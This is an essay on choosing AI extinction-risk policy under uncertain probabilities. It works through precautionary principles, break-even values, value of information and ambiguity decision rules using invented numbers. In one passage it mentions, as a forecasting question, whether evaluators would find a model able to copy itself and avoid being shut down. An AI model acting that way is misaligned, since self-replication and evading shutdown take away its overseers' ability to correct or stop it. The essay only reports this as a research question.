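Two American decisions based on intelligence show why the distinction matters. In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor had a military purpose, but they couldn't find the other parts of a weapons programme. The head of the CIA told President Bush that he had low confidence that one existed, and Bush decided not to strike. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, one CIA official put the chance that he was in the compound at 95% and another at 60%. President Obama asked why they differed, and learned that the second official was wary of circumstantial evidence after the agency's mistakes about Iraq. Obama ordered the raid once he was unlikely to learn more from further study and risked losing the target by waiting.

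Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the idea on 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington. Each read about three decisions, including a hostage rescue with either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. The probability and the description of confidence in it varied at random. All three parts of the description affected how participants judged the decisions, and the likelihood that the estimate would change had its largest effect on whether they wanted to wait for more information. People can evidently use these distinctions, at least in a survey, but the experiment didn't test whether doing so improves their decisions.

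A report on AI might put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. It might add that this figure rests mostly on judgement, that informed estimates run from almost zero to over 20%, and that another year's research would probably not change the figure much. The reliance on judgement and the wide range of estimates support Narayanan and Kapoor's case against costly restrictions. The case for waiting is weaker if more research is unlikely to change the estimate. In standard decision theory, only the probability matters for a choice that has to be made now. The other information helps a government decide when to act and what it can justify to the public.

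### The precautionary principle

The best-known way to act without a number is the precautionary principle. Some philosophers defend it as a rule for rational choice under uncertainty or ignorance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak version, in which governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, by a group of scientists, officials and activists, is stronger because it drops the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible and puts the burden of proof on the people who propose an activity.

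The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes four versions of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein (2003) lists from weak to strong in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The last column of the table adds an invented rule for AI.

| Version | What it requires | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty is no bar to regulation | Legislators may act before anyone proves the danger |
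| Margin of safety | Keep activity below the level where harm appears | Cap AI abilities well below the level that failed safety tests |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards unless the risk is shown to be negligible | Require the strongest known containment |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the risk is shown to be negligible | No superintelligence until its makers show it is safe |

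Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle but thinks the strong ones give no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A ban on advanced AI might delay cures, for example, so the principle, taken literally, would forbid both the ban and the AI. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the dangers. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, for instance, and fear new technology more than nature. Governments also differ in which risks they treat cautiously. When he wrote, Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

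According to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, critics call weak versions of the principle trivial and strong versions incoherent. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, tries to escape this dilemma by treating the strong version as a presumption, which a company can overturn with evidence. American drug approval already works this way. A manufacturer has to show that a new drug is safe and effective, and few people think this has paralysed medicine. The regulator can also ask for proof that the benefits exceed the costs. Sachs doesn't recommend the approach for every risk.

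This answers the charge of paralysis, because one party has to produce evidence and the other has to judge it. It works less well for AI extinction than for drugs, because an AI company can't test whether its system would kill everyone the way a drug company can test a drug on a few thousand patients. The AI company could show that its system lacks certain dangerous abilities, or that containment held under attack. But to conclude from this that the risk is negligible, it would need the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

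A more modest repair to the precautionary principle is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines similarly call for proportionate measures and for comparing the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. These versions are sensible, but they bring back the weighing of likelihoods that the principle seemed to avoid. Even the strong version, as Sunstein defines it, requires a threat to be scientifically plausible, so somebody has to decide how plausible it must be.

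### Testing policies at both ends

Narayanan and Kapoor end by arguing that governments should choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Governments can apply this test without agreeing on a number. The reader who questioned their confidence accepted the test but asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high.

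Adding the second half changes which policies pass. A voluntary code of conduct might do some good at almost no cost if the risk is negligible, but achieve almost nothing if the risk is 20%. A permanent ban has the opposite problem. Keeping a record of containment failures is more likely to pass both halves.

The first half is too strict if governments take it literally. A policy whose only benefit is a lower risk of extinction can't be helpful on balance when that risk is negligible, however little it costs. The town below the dam would have to reject lowering its reservoir because this leaves it £2.8 million worse off than doing nothing at the low estimate, even though it leaves the town £177 million better off at the high estimate. Most towns would accept that trade, so governments should instead compare how much a policy would lose if the risk is negligible with how much it would save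 if the risk is high.

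## Finding out whether the estimate matters to the choice

A government doesn't need to settle a disagreement about extinction risk if the same policy is best under every estimate it takes seriously. Before paying for better forecasts, it can work out the probability at which its best choice would change and check whether the estimates all fall on the same side. When nobody can estimate the probability precisely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking similar questions, such as which assumptions matter and what evidence would change the assessment.

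### Three invented policies

A hypothetical choice makes this method easier to compare with others. Its numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence for or against any real policy.

Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm, in whatever unit the government uses to weigh money, lives and anything else it values. If the government does nothing, the probability of catastrophe over some fixed period is *p*. The government has three options.

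| Policy | Cost | Risk that remains | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | *p* | 10,000*p* |
| Safeguards | 2 | 0.7*p* | 2 + 7,000*p* |
| Halt | 50 | 0.2*p* | 50 + 2,000*p* |

Safeguards are cheap and remove 30% of the risk, while a halt is expensive and removes 80%. A halt leaves the other 20% because, say, some developers carry on in secret.

The break-even probability of two policies is the risk level at which they have the same expected loss. For Proceed and Safeguards, 10,000*p* = 2 + 7,000*p*, so *p* is 2/3,000, or about 0.067%. For Safeguards and Halt, 2 + 7,000*p* = 50 + 2,000*p*, so *p* is 48/5,000, or 0.96%. Proceed therefore has the lowest expected loss below about 0.067%, Safeguards between that and 0.96%, and Halt above 0.96%. Proceed and Halt break even at 0.625%, but Safeguards has a lower expected loss than either at that point.

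| Risk if the government proceeds | Proceed | Safeguards | Halt | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 2.7 | 50.2 | Proceed |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 52 | Safeguards |
| 0.38% | 38 | 28.6 | 57.6 | Safeguards |
| 0.9% | 90 | 65 | 68 | Safeguards |
| 3% | 300 | 212 | 110 | Halt |
| 10% | 1,000 | 702 | 250 | Halt |

The Persuasion Tournament's median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. These fall on opposite sides of the second break-even point, so a government facing this choice would have good reason to care which group is right. But two forecasters who estimate the risk at 0.1% and 0.9% should recommend the same policy, even though their estimates differ by a factor of nine. Geoffrey Hinton, at 10%, and Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, should also agree with each other on the policy. It is more useful to ask which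 side of a break-even point the risk is on, which is often easier to determine than the exact risk.

An estimate on the wrong side of the switch point matters little if the true risk is close to that point. Halt is better than Safeguards by only 2 units at a risk of 1%, but by 102 units at 3%.

The same check shows when a dispute about how to pool estimates matters. In an earlier example, a government pooled five estimates with a mean of 4.2%, a median of 0.1% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.12%. Here the median and the geometric mean of odds both lead to Safeguards, so nobody needs to choose between them. The mean leads to Halt, so the choice between it and the other two does matter.

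Officials must also check that a forecast describes the risk under Proceed. If a forecaster who says 0.38% expects safeguards like these, the risk under Proceed is about 0.54%, and Safeguards is still the best policy. If the same forecaster expects a halt instead, the risk under Proceed is 1.9%, and the government should choose Halt.

### Break-even analysis in official guidance

British officials already use this method for ordinary spending. *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's guidance on assessing public projects, calls the break-even point a "switching value". It tells officials to calculate it for at least their preferred option, and to test how changing other key assumptions affects the result.

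In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an invented project called Willow has benefits worth £3.54 million, an initial investment of £2 million and other costs of £958,000. The investment could therefore rise to about £2.58 million, an overrun of 29%, before the project's costs exceeded its benefits. Officials can then look up how often similar projects overrun by that much. There is no comparable record for extinction risk, so deciding whether *p* is above 0.96% still takes judgement.

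Even so, the method has an advantage when probability estimates are weak. HM Treasury warns that estimating the probabilities of different scenarios can give an analysis "spurious accuracy". A break-even calculation produces a value of *p* for people to debate, without needing an estimate of *p* first.

American agencies use break-even analysis mostly for benefits they can't measure. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2024) recommends working out how large such benefits would have to be to justify a rule's costs. He wrote in *Nonquantifiable* (2013) that the method is most useful when an agency can identify a lower or upper bound. For example, agencies then valued a life at roughly $9 million, which might serve as an upper bound for the value of preventing a harm less serious than death.

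*Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein, notes that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) strongly recommends reporting break-even values, but that Sunstein's enthusiasm for the method goes beyond official policy. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, OMB replaced its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis in 2023 and restored it in February 2025.

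Bounds on the risk can settle the choice in the invented example without a best estimate. If officials are confident that the risk is at least 1%, they should choose Halt, however much higher it is. If they are confident that it lies between 0.1% and 0.9%, they should choose Safeguards. But if they are confident only that it lies between 0.38% and 3%, break-even analysis leaves the choice open, and it may be worth paying to learn more.

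### The value of information

The value of information is how much the expected loss would fall if the government learned something before choosing. Suppose the world is either high-risk, with *p* at 10%, or low-risk, with *p* at 0.1%. The government assigns probability *w* to the high-risk world. The table shows the expected loss in each world, and the average for two values of *w*.

| Policy | High-risk world | Low-risk world | Average if *w* = 30% | Average if *w* = 5% |
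|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1,000 | 10 | 307 | 59.5 |
| Safeguards | 702 | 9 | 216.9 | 43.65 |
| Halt | 250 | 52 | 111.4 | 61.9 |
| Learn which world it is, then choose | 250 | 9 | 81.3 | 21.05 |

If *w* is 30%, the best choice without further information is Halt, with an expected loss of 111.4 units. A government that knew which world it was in would choose Halt in the high-risk world and Safeguards in the low-risk one, for an expected loss of 81.3. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 30.1 units, all of which comes from the 70% chance that the world is low-risk and the government saves 43 units by avoiding an unnecessary halt.

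If *w* is 5%, the best choice is Safeguards, at 43.65, and knowledge is worth 22.6 units. The benefit now comes from the 5% chance of finding out that the world is high-risk, in which case switching to Halt saves 452 units. In the first case, it came from the chance of finding out that the danger is small.

Perfect knowledge is worth most, about 39 units, when *w* is 8.7%. At that point Safeguards and Halt have the same expected loss, so the government has no reason to prefer either. As *w* approaches 0% or 100%, the value falls towards zero because the government is already almost certain of what it would find.

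The average risk alone doesn't show how much there is to learn. When *w* is 30%, the average is 3.07%. A government certain that the risk was exactly 3.07% would also choose Halt, with the same expected loss of 111.4, but would have no reason to pay for research on the risk level. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend stating confidence separately, and one practical use of doing so is to help show whether such research could be worthwhile.

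### Research that cannot change the choice

By this definition, research that cannot change the choice has no value. If the government thought that risks of 10% and 20% were equally likely, finding out which was right would move its estimate up or down by a third, but it would choose Halt either way. Research can have other benefits, such as persuading the public or suggesting better safeguards, but those need a separate argument.

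Research that changes the choice may still be worth very little. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.9% or 1.1%, the government's choice between Safeguards and Halt depends on which figure is correct. Finding out would save only 1.5 units on average, because the two policies are almost equally good at both risk levels.

The value of perfect knowledge is only an upper limit on the value of a real study. Suppose a study identifies the right world 80% of the time, whichever world it is. A government that starts with *w* at 30% and gets a low-risk result should lower *w* to about 9.7%. That is still above 8.7%, the point where the best choice switches, so the government should choose Halt whatever the study finds, and the study has no value to it. A study that was right 90% of the time would be worth 13.5 units.

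The 80% study is, however, worth 9.9 units to a government that starts with *w* at 5%, because a high-risk result should lead that government to raise *w* to 17% and switch to Halt. Officials should therefore write down which results would make them change policy before they commission research on extinction risk. If no plausible result would, they can spend the money on something else.

These figures apply only if the research produces an answer before the government has to act. If it takes years, the risk during those years is a reason not to wait.

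### Changing beliefs and changing decisions

Forecasters sometimes use "value of information" in a different sense. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) use it to mean how much the answer to a question is expected to change someone's probability of extinction. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, about events that would change their minds, and turned the responses into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would affect their own forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100.

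In a comparison with popular questions from forecasting websites, the highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. The superforecasters expected the answer to resolve about 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. These numbers are rough because there were only eight forecasters, who often spent no more than a minute on a question, but the method did seem to find better questions.

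A question can score well on this measure without being useful to the government in the invented example. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, and the answer to a question would move that estimate to 19% or 1% with equal probability. The answer would resolve about 17% of the uncertainty, but Halt is the best policy at both 19% and 1%. Another forecaster puts the risk at 0.6%, and the answer to a different question would move that estimate to 1.1% or 0.1%. This answer would resolve only 7% of the uncertainty, but it is worth 3.5 units because the best policy changes if the estimate rises to 1.1%. A funder choosing between the two questions should pay for the second.

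Measuring how much beliefs would change is still useful when nobody has specified the policies yet, or when different governments face different choices. It also gives some idea of how far research might settle a disagreement. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to look for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one.

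In the invented example, a shift of that size would leave the concerned group recommending Halt and the sceptics recommending Safeguards. The sceptics' estimate would have to rise eightfold to change their recommendation. The one-point shift is an average, though, so there could still be a small chance of a much larger change. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views.

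A government that can't tell which group is right can still choose before they agree. If it gives the concerned group's estimate of 20% a weight of more than about 4%, and gives the remaining weight to the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, its average is above 0.96% and it should choose Halt. Deciding whether the concerned group deserves that much weight is a much narrower task than deciding who is right.

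### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the idea to global catastrophic risks (GCRs) by comparing two ways to reduce them. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years but help only against asteroids that astronomers can see coming. Storing a year's food for seven billion people would cost $1,800 billion but also help people survive a nuclear war or the impact of an undetected dark comet. Barrett assumed that each measure would remove between 10% and 90% of the risks it addressed.

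When he left out nuclear war, asteroid tracking removed about 20 times as much risk per dollar as the food. When he included it, the food removed about two and a half times as much as the tracking. The order reversed because he assumed that nuclear war was far more likely than an impact. He put the most likely chance of nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 a year, compared with roughly 1 in 2 million for an undiscovered visible asteroid. Even a precise study of asteroids alone would have missed the probability of nuclear war, which mattered most to the choice.

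Barrett asked how much a funder could spend on research without paying more for each unit of risk removed. He wanted to avoid putting a price on a global catastrophe, because published values ran from $10 billion to infinity. Suppose the best option known so far costs $10 billion, and research would reveal another $10 billion option that removes one and a half times as much risk. The funder could then spend up to $5 billion on the research without paying more per unit.

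By this measure, perfect information was worth about $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. With nuclear war included, there was a 20% chance that asteroid tracking would prove better than the food. Without it, there was only a 0.1% chance that the best option would change, so $400 million seems high. If all of that value came from changed choices, each change would have to be worth about $400 billion on average, which is conceivable only because the food costs so much.

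Barrett notes that his formula can give research a positive value even when the findings don't change which option is best. That can't happen in the two-world example, where the government gains from research only by acting differently. He describes his models as very simple and purely illustrative, so neither dollar figure should go into a budget.

### Varying the loss and the effectiveness

Break-even points depend on the other inputs, which may be no better known than *p*. The loss of 10,000 units stands for an average over many possible catastrophes, some much worse than others, and includes a judgement about future generations. The shares of risk that Safeguards and Halt remove are also guesses. The table changes one assumption at a time.

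| Changed assumption | Proceed gives way to Safeguards at | Safeguards gives way to Halt at | Best at 0.38% | Best at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067% | 0.96% | Safeguards | Halt |
| Loss is 1,000 | 0.67% | 9.6% | Proceed | Safeguards |
| Loss is 100,000 | 0.0067% | 0.096% | Halt | Halt |
| Safeguards remove 10% of the risk | 0.2% | 0.69% | Safeguards | Halt |
| Safeguards remove 70% of the risk | 0.029% | 4.8% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
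| Halt removes 50% of the risk | 0.067% | 2.4% | Safeguards | Halt |
| Halt costs 200 | 0.067% | 3.96% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The loss has the largest effect here. Both tournament medians lead to Halt if the loss is above about 25,300 units, and to Safeguards if it is between about 1,750 and 3,200. So two officials who accept the same forecast may want different policies if only one of them counts future generations.

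Officials can also calculate a break-even point for a policy's effectiveness. At a risk of 3%, Halt is better than Safeguards only if it removes more than 46% of the risk. Someone who accepts the AI experts' median but expects other countries to ignore the halt could reasonably prefer Safeguards.

Research on policies may therefore be worth more than research on the risk. In the two-worlds example with *w* at 30%, suppose now that Halt is equally likely to remove 80% or 20% of the risk. Halt is still the best choice without more information, with an expected loss of 203.5. Learning which world we are in would be worth 32.2 units, and learning how well Halt works would be worth 39.4. A government in this position should find out whether it can enforce a halt before it pays for another survey of forecasters.

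## Decision rules for a range of probabilities

Suppose the government's advisers can only say that the risk is between 0.01% and 3%. Proceed, Safeguards and Halt each have the lowest expected loss somewhere in that range, so break-even analysis can't rule out any of them. The government could weight the estimates and average them, but it may have no good reason to prefer one set of weights to another. Economists and philosophers have developed rules that use the range itself, and these rules don't always lead to the same policy.

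### Ellsberg's urns

Much of this work goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which described choices in which many reasonable people don't act as if they had an exact probability in mind. In one version, urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, all black or red, but the bettor isn't told how many of each. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the winning colour. Many people would rather bet on urn A than on urn B, whether the winning colour is black or red.

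No single probability can explain this. Preferring urn A when black wins implies believing that black has less than a 50% chance in urn B, and preferring it when red wins implies believing the same about red, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

A range can explain it. Suppose someone thinks the chance of black from urn B is anywhere from 30% to 70%, which puts red in the same range. If they judge each bet by its lowest possible expected value, either bet on urn B is worth $30 and either bet on urn A is worth $50. Philosophers call the set of probabilities in such a range an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each assign exact probabilities. The members disagree about the chance of black, but they all agree that the chances of black and red add up to 100%.

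Not everyone thinks Ellsberg's choices are rational. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people are wary of urn B because, in real life, someone who offers a bet often knows more than they do. But people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two, according to Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*.

### The worst case

The least controversial rule is unanimity, which ranks one policy above another only if the first has a lower expected loss at every probability in the range. If the range were 0.1% to 0.9%, Safeguards would rank above every other policy. Over the range from 0.01% to 3%, no policy has a lower expected loss than any other at every probability, so the rule gives no guidance.

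Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published in its final form in 1989, proposed a rule that always gives an answer. For each policy, find the largest expected loss at any probability in the range, then choose the policy for which this is smallest:

choose the policy that minimises max *L*(*p*)

Here *L*(*p*) is the policy's expected loss at risk *p*. All three policies do worst at the top of the range, where the expected loss is 300 for Proceed, 212 for Safeguards and 110 for Halt, so the rule selects Halt.

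Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions acts as if they were following this rule with some set of probabilities. One condition, about hedging, is that if you find a bet on black from urn B as good as a bet on red, you like a half share of each at least as much as either full bet. Together, the half shares pay $50 whatever the colour, so they remove the uncertainty.

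The main objection is that the rule ignores everything except the worst case. In this example, the government acts exactly as if it were certain the risk was 3%, even if nearly all its advisers think the risk is below 0.4%. In Hill's more extreme example, the chance of drawing black from urn B could be anything from 0% to 100%. Under the rule, betting on black from that urn is worse than betting on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones.

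The range is harder to interpret if it contains only the probabilities a person takes seriously, as a defender can propose, rather than every probability the evidence doesn't rule out. Someone who uses 40% to 60% for urn B may know something about the urn, or may just be more willing to tolerate uncertainty. The theorem derives the range from people's choices, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

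When experts supply the range of probabilities and officials supply the value judgments, they can count the same caution twice. This happens if experts widen the range to be on the safe side and officials then plan for its worst end.

### Mixing the best and worst cases

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a less extreme rule, which scores each policy by a mixture of its largest and smallest expected losses:

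score = *α* × largest loss + (1 − *α*) × smallest loss

The weight *α* runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for someone who considers only the worst case. Losses are smallest at a risk of 0.01%, where they are 2.7 for Safeguards and 50.2 for Halt. Safeguards therefore scores 2.7 + 209.3*α* and Halt scores 50.2 + 59.8*α*. Proceed has the lowest score when *α* is below about 0.02, Safeguards when it is between about 0.02 and 0.32, and Halt when it is higher.

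The evidence doesn't determine which *α* the government should use. In this example, the government can't use the rule to avoid choosing a single probability, because every policy's loss rises linearly with *p* and choosing *α* therefore amounts to choosing a value of *p*. An *α* of 0.32 leads to the same choice as a risk of 0.96%, the earlier break-even point between Safeguards and Halt.

Another problem arises when losses don't change linearly with the probability. Suppose two versions of Safeguards do equally well at 0.01% and at 3%, but one does much better at 1%. The Hurwicz rule and the worst-case rule both rank them as equally good. For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object in *Tough enough?* that both rules give the most extreme probabilities too much influence.

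### Minimax regret

Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy at the same probability:

regret = *L*(*p*) − the lowest expected loss of any policy at *p*

The minimax regret rule, which Leonard Savage discussed in the 1950s, chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In this example, each policy's regret is largest at one end of the range, so only the ends need checking.

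| Policy | Regret at 0.01% | Regret at 3% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Safeguards | 1.7 | 102 | 102 |
| Halt | 49.2 | 0 | 49.2 |

Halt is also the best option under minimax regret, but for a different reason. The worst-case rule gives no weight to the 50 units that a halt would waste if the danger turned out to be tiny. Minimax regret compares them with the 102 units that the government would lose by relying on Safeguards if the risk were 3%.

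*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025), a review of economic models of climate change, describes the worst-case rule as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. The two rules disagree here if the top of the range is lowered to 1.5%. The worst-case rule still picks Halt, because its loss would be 80, compared with 107 for Safeguards. Minimax regret picks Safeguards, whose largest regret is now 27, and switches to Halt only when the top of the range passes about 1.9%.

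The standard objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the upper end of the range is 1.93%. With all three policies available, Halt's largest regret is 49.2 and Safeguards' is 48.5, so Safeguards wins. If a court then rules out Proceed, Halt's regret at the low end falls to 47.5, because Safeguards is the best remaining policy there. Halt now wins, although neither policy has changed and the danger is the same.

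The margin in that case is tiny, so the switch makes little difference. But a lobby group could exploit the same weakness by adding an option to the list purely to change how the others compare.

### Setting a loss limit

Another approach is to decide how large a loss would be acceptable and choose the policy that stays within that limit over the widest range of circumstances. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this robust satisficing and proposes it for cases where maximising expected value would be self-deceptive. Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory turns it into a calculation of how wrong a best estimate could be before the loss became unacceptable.

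For the three policies, the highest risk that keeps the expected loss within a limit is

(limit − cost of the policy) / (10,000 × share of the risk that remains)

| Policy | Highest risk within a limit of 100 | Highest risk within a limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1% | 0.4% |
| Safeguards | 1.4% | 0.54% |
| Halt | 2.5% | Never within the limit |

If the best estimate is 0.38% and the limit is 100, Halt stays within the limit until the risk is 2.12 percentage points above the estimate, and Safeguards until it is 1.02 points above, so Halt is the most robust policy. If the limit is 40, Halt exceeds it even at zero risk because it costs 50, and Safeguards is the most robust.

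The choice of policy therefore depends on the limit. It switches to Halt above 69.2 units, so an official who wants a halt need only argue for a limit higher than that. The method also ignores how far a policy's loss exceeds the limit. With a limit of 40, Safeguards is the most robust choice even though its loss at a probability of 3% would be 212, nearly twice that of Halt.

These problems are smaller when the limit has a meaning outside the calculation. A hospital system that can treat only 10,000 patients at once has a natural limit, and so does a government that can borrow only so much. Extinction has no such limit partway up the scale, so a government would have to decide how much expected loss to accept.

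### Probabilities as voters

Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing by treating each probability in the range as a voter. Under Martin Starr's 1966 rule, each voter backs only the policy that is best at that probability. Under robust satisficing, as in approval voting, each voter can back every policy that is acceptable at that probability.

Approval voting has the advantage that similar policies don't split the vote. If the voters are spread evenly from 0.01% to 3%, Halt is the best policy for 68% of them and Safeguards for 30%. If officials draft three slightly different versions of the halt, each best for a third of Halt's supporters, each version gets about 23% and Safeguards wins under Starr's rule. With approval voting and a loss limit of 100, every version still gets about 83%, because voters who approve of a halt can vote for all three.

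Analysts who use robust satisficing often set a limit on regret, but adding an option can then change which policy wins. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore want a fixed limit on the loss instead. A fixed limit also fits what people mean by a catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, in which case every policy would have zero regret.

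The two philosophers take seriously a difficulty with counting voters. Spreading the voters evenly looks a lot like saying every probability in the range is equally likely, which is the sort of claim the government was trying to avoid. It also isn't clear what "evenly" means. If the voters are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, so that as many lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%, Halt's share under Starr's rule falls from 68% to 20%, and Safeguards wins with 47%.

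Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that weights are probabilities only if exactly one member of the range is correct. If the evidence is too thin to support any exact number, the right response is the range as a whole, and counting its members doesn't mean guessing which is correct. They admit that analysts often undermine this defence by describing the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

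In the three-policy example, approval voting avoids the problem anyway. With a limit of 100, every voter who accepts Safeguards also accepts Halt, so Halt gets at least as many votes however the voters are spread. This won't be true of every choice, and Mogensen and Thorstad concede that some other voting method might be better.

### Weighting bad outcomes more heavily

Some economists would rather keep the probabilities and change how people respond to not knowing them. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, assign a weight to each probability in the range but don't simply average the expected losses. They first transform each one with a function, *φ*, that reflects how much the decision-maker dislikes uncertainty about the probability itself. Put in terms of losses, the rule is to minimise

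the weighted average of *φ*(*L*(*p*))

If *φ* leaves the losses unchanged, this is ordinary averaging. If *φ* squares them, a policy that might lose 200 or nothing counts as worse than one that would certainly lose 100.

Suppose the risk is either 0.01% or 3%. With ordinary averaging, the government should choose Halt if it gives the 3% figure more than a 32% chance of being correct. If it squares the losses, the threshold falls to about 7%, and if it cubes them, to about 1.5%. As *φ* becomes steeper, the rule approaches the worst-case rule.

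This rule separates what the government believes, which is expressed in the weights, from how much it dislikes uncertainty, which is expressed in *φ*. Forecasters could supply the weights and elected officials could choose *φ*. Unlike the worst-case rule, the rule also responds when most of the evidence points towards the low end of the range.

But the government needs the weights, and if it had good ones, it could have calculated an average risk instead. Hill also reports the complaint that the amount of evidence behind a probability is a matter of fact, yet this rule accounts for it through *φ*, which is a matter of taste. Two governments with the same weights and the same *φ* will act alike even if one has studied the danger for decades and the other has guessed.

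### Ranges that widen with the stakes

Hill and the philosopher Richard Bradley favour rules that take account of how confident people are. Experts would give several ranges, one inside another, with more confidence in the wider ones. The higher the stakes of a decision, the wider the range officials should use.

Suppose experts are fairly confident that the risk is between 0.1% and 0.9%, but highly confident only that it is between 0.01% and 3%. For a choice with the same structure but a thousandth of the costs and losses, officials might use the narrow range, and the worst-case rule would then select Safeguards. For the full-sized choice they would use the wide range, and the same rule would select Halt. If they used a single range for both choices, the rule would select the same option each time.

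Requiring more confidence when the stakes are higher matches how people behave in other settings. A doctor might prescribe a skin cream on a hunch but would want much better evidence before amputating a leg. This approach also divides the work sensibly, because experts report the probability ranges and officials decide how much confidence each decision requires.

For extinction, though, the advantage mostly disappears. Hardly any decision has higher stakes, so officials would always use the widest range. Under the worst-case rule, they would then be back to planning for the highest estimate that anyone takes seriously. The approach would be more useful for smaller decisions about AI, such as whether to pay for a one-year trial of safety inspections.

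### When a halt might backfire

So far we have assumed that Halt removes 80% of the risk. But a halt could drive development into secret laboratories with worse safety practices, or give the lead to a less careful country. Suppose that Halt could have any effect from removing 80% of the risk to raising it by 20%, while Safeguards still removes 30%.

At a risk of 3%, Halt's expected loss could now be as high as 50 + 1.2 × 300 = 410. Safeguards would lose 212, so Halt's largest regret is 198. The largest regret for Safeguards is still 102, which occurs if the halt would have worked. The minimax-regret choice therefore changes to Safeguards, as does the choice under at least one other rule.

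| Rule | Halt removes 80% of the risk | Halt's effect is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Halt | Safeguards |
| Hurwicz, with *α* at 0.5 | Halt | Safeguards |
| Minimax regret | Halt | Safeguards |
| Loss limit of 100 | Halt | Safeguards |
| Loss limit of 40 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

Uncertainty about the policy's effect has changed more of these results than any disagreement about the risk within the range could. If Halt's effect is uncertain in this way, raising the top of the range from 3% to 10% or 20% doesn't make Halt the choice again under the worst-case or minimax regret rule. A higher risk makes a successful halt more valuable but a failed one more harmful.

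With the top of the range at 3%, minimax regret selects Halt as long as the government can be sure that it would remove at least 12% of the risk. The worst-case rule requires at least 46%. A study that ruled out the backfire could therefore change the decision even if it left the exact benefit unknown.

These rules can also give too much weight to a remote possibility. If there is a 90% chance that Halt removes 80% of the risk and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 20%, its average loss at a 3% risk is 140, compared with 212 for Safeguards. Minimax regret still selects Safeguards, and would do so even if the chance of a backfire were one in a million. So the government has to decide which possible failures to consider before it applies the rule.

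Analysts should also question the assumed effects of every active policy equally. Suppose Safeguards might remove anywhere from none to half of the risk, while Halt remains as uncertain as before. The largest regrets are then 190 for Proceed, 192 for Safeguards and 258 for Halt, which narrowly favors Proceed. Part of this advantage is artificial, because the example measures the other policies against Proceed and so assigns no uncertainty to Proceed itself.

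### Where the range comes from

Someone still has to choose the ends of a range, even though a range looks more modest than a single estimate. With Halt's effect fixed at 80% again, the low end hardly matters. Raising it from 0.01% to 0.1% moves the point at which minimax regret switches to Halt only from 1.94% to 1.82%. The high end can determine which policy the rule selects, and it usually comes from the same surveys that produced the disputed estimates.

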